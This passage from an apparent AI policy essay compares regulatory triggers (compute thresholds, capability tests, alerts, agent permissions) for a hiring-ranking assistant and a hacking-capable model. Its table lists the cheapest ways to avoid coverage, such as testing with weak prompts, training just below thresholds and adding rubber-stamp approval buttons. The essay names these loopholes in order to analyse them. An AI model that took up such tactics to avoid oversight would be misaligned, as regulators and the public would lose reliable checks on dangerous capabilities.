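Testing a random 5% of the 888 models that the filter left out would cost about 8.9 million euros and have only about a one-in-four chance of finding any of the 6 dangerous ones. Alerts from researchers, employees and victims would be more useful. If they led to 20 extra tests and 3 of those models were dangerous, the regulator would find two or three of them for 4 million euros. Alerts from the EU's scientific panel are a version of this approach.

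Some duties should apply as soon as a developer crosses the threshold, because a thief could copy the model before testing is finished. Notifying the regulator and protecting the model are light enough burdens to require of every such developer.

After the test, the law can add duties for particular uses. For example, a company might need approval, in addition to the developer's vetting, before letting an agent use a strong hacking model on live systems. But an employer's duties should apply whenever software influences a hiring decision, regardless of the filter and the test, which would never pick out an old scoring formula.

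### Both cases under every trigger

The comparison below treats each trigger as the only one and applies the medical and vehicle tests to AI by analogy. "Cheapest" means the least costly plausible way to avoid coverage, lawful or not.

| Trigger | Case A: who is covered, and when | Case B: who is covered, and when | Cheapest way to avoid coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose, as in the EU high-risk rules | Provider before sale if its materials leave hiring open; otherwise probably the employer when it starts ranking | Nobody, because hacking is not a listed use | A: exclude hiring consistently and leave the duties to the employer. B: nothing needed |
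| Objective intent, as in US device law | Provider, once evidence shows that it intends hiring use | Developer, once evidence shows that it intends hacking use | Publish a disclaimer and keep few records of customers' use |
| Declared automation level | Nobody, if the provider calls the product an assistant | Nobody, if the developer says a person supervises the model | Describe the system as supervised |
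| Training compute | Model developer before training, if the run is large enough; the employer has no duties | Developer before training, if the run is large enough | Distil a larger model or train just below the threshold |
| Measured capability | Nobody, because the assistant has no unusual ability | Developer, once tests reveal the hacking ability | Test with weak prompts and tools |
| Decision or setting | Employer, when the ranking influences hiring | The criminal, who will ignore the duty | A: hide the use or claim that a person reviews every application. B: attack anonymously |
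| Agent permissions | Employer, before the assistant can reject people unaided | Whoever gives an agent access to live systems; a criminal will ignore the duty | Add an approval button that someone clicks without reading |
| Number of users | Provider, after its user count passes the threshold | Developer, after its user count passes the threshold | Count only the users of one feature |
| Release | Provider at launch | Developer at launch | Keep the model for internal use |
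| Extensive internal use | Nobody, because the harm comes from a customer | Developer before launch, if staff rely on the model | Call the use a limited trial |
| Intent, or a foreseeable result without safeguards | Provider before sale | Developer before sale | Add a weak filter and call it adequate |
| Compute plus revenue, as in SB 53 | Large AI developers, but with no duties about this ranking | Developer when training starts, with the heaviest duties only above the revenue threshold | Train just below 10^26 operations |
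| Company spending | Large AI developers, but with no duties about this ranking | Developer, once its spending passes the threshold | Have a smaller, unaffiliated company build the model |
| Compute filter, then tests, with separate rules for uses | Employer, when the ranking influences hiring | Developer: light duties before training, and heavy ones after a dangerous test result | A: hide the use. B: stay below the filter and avoid alerts |
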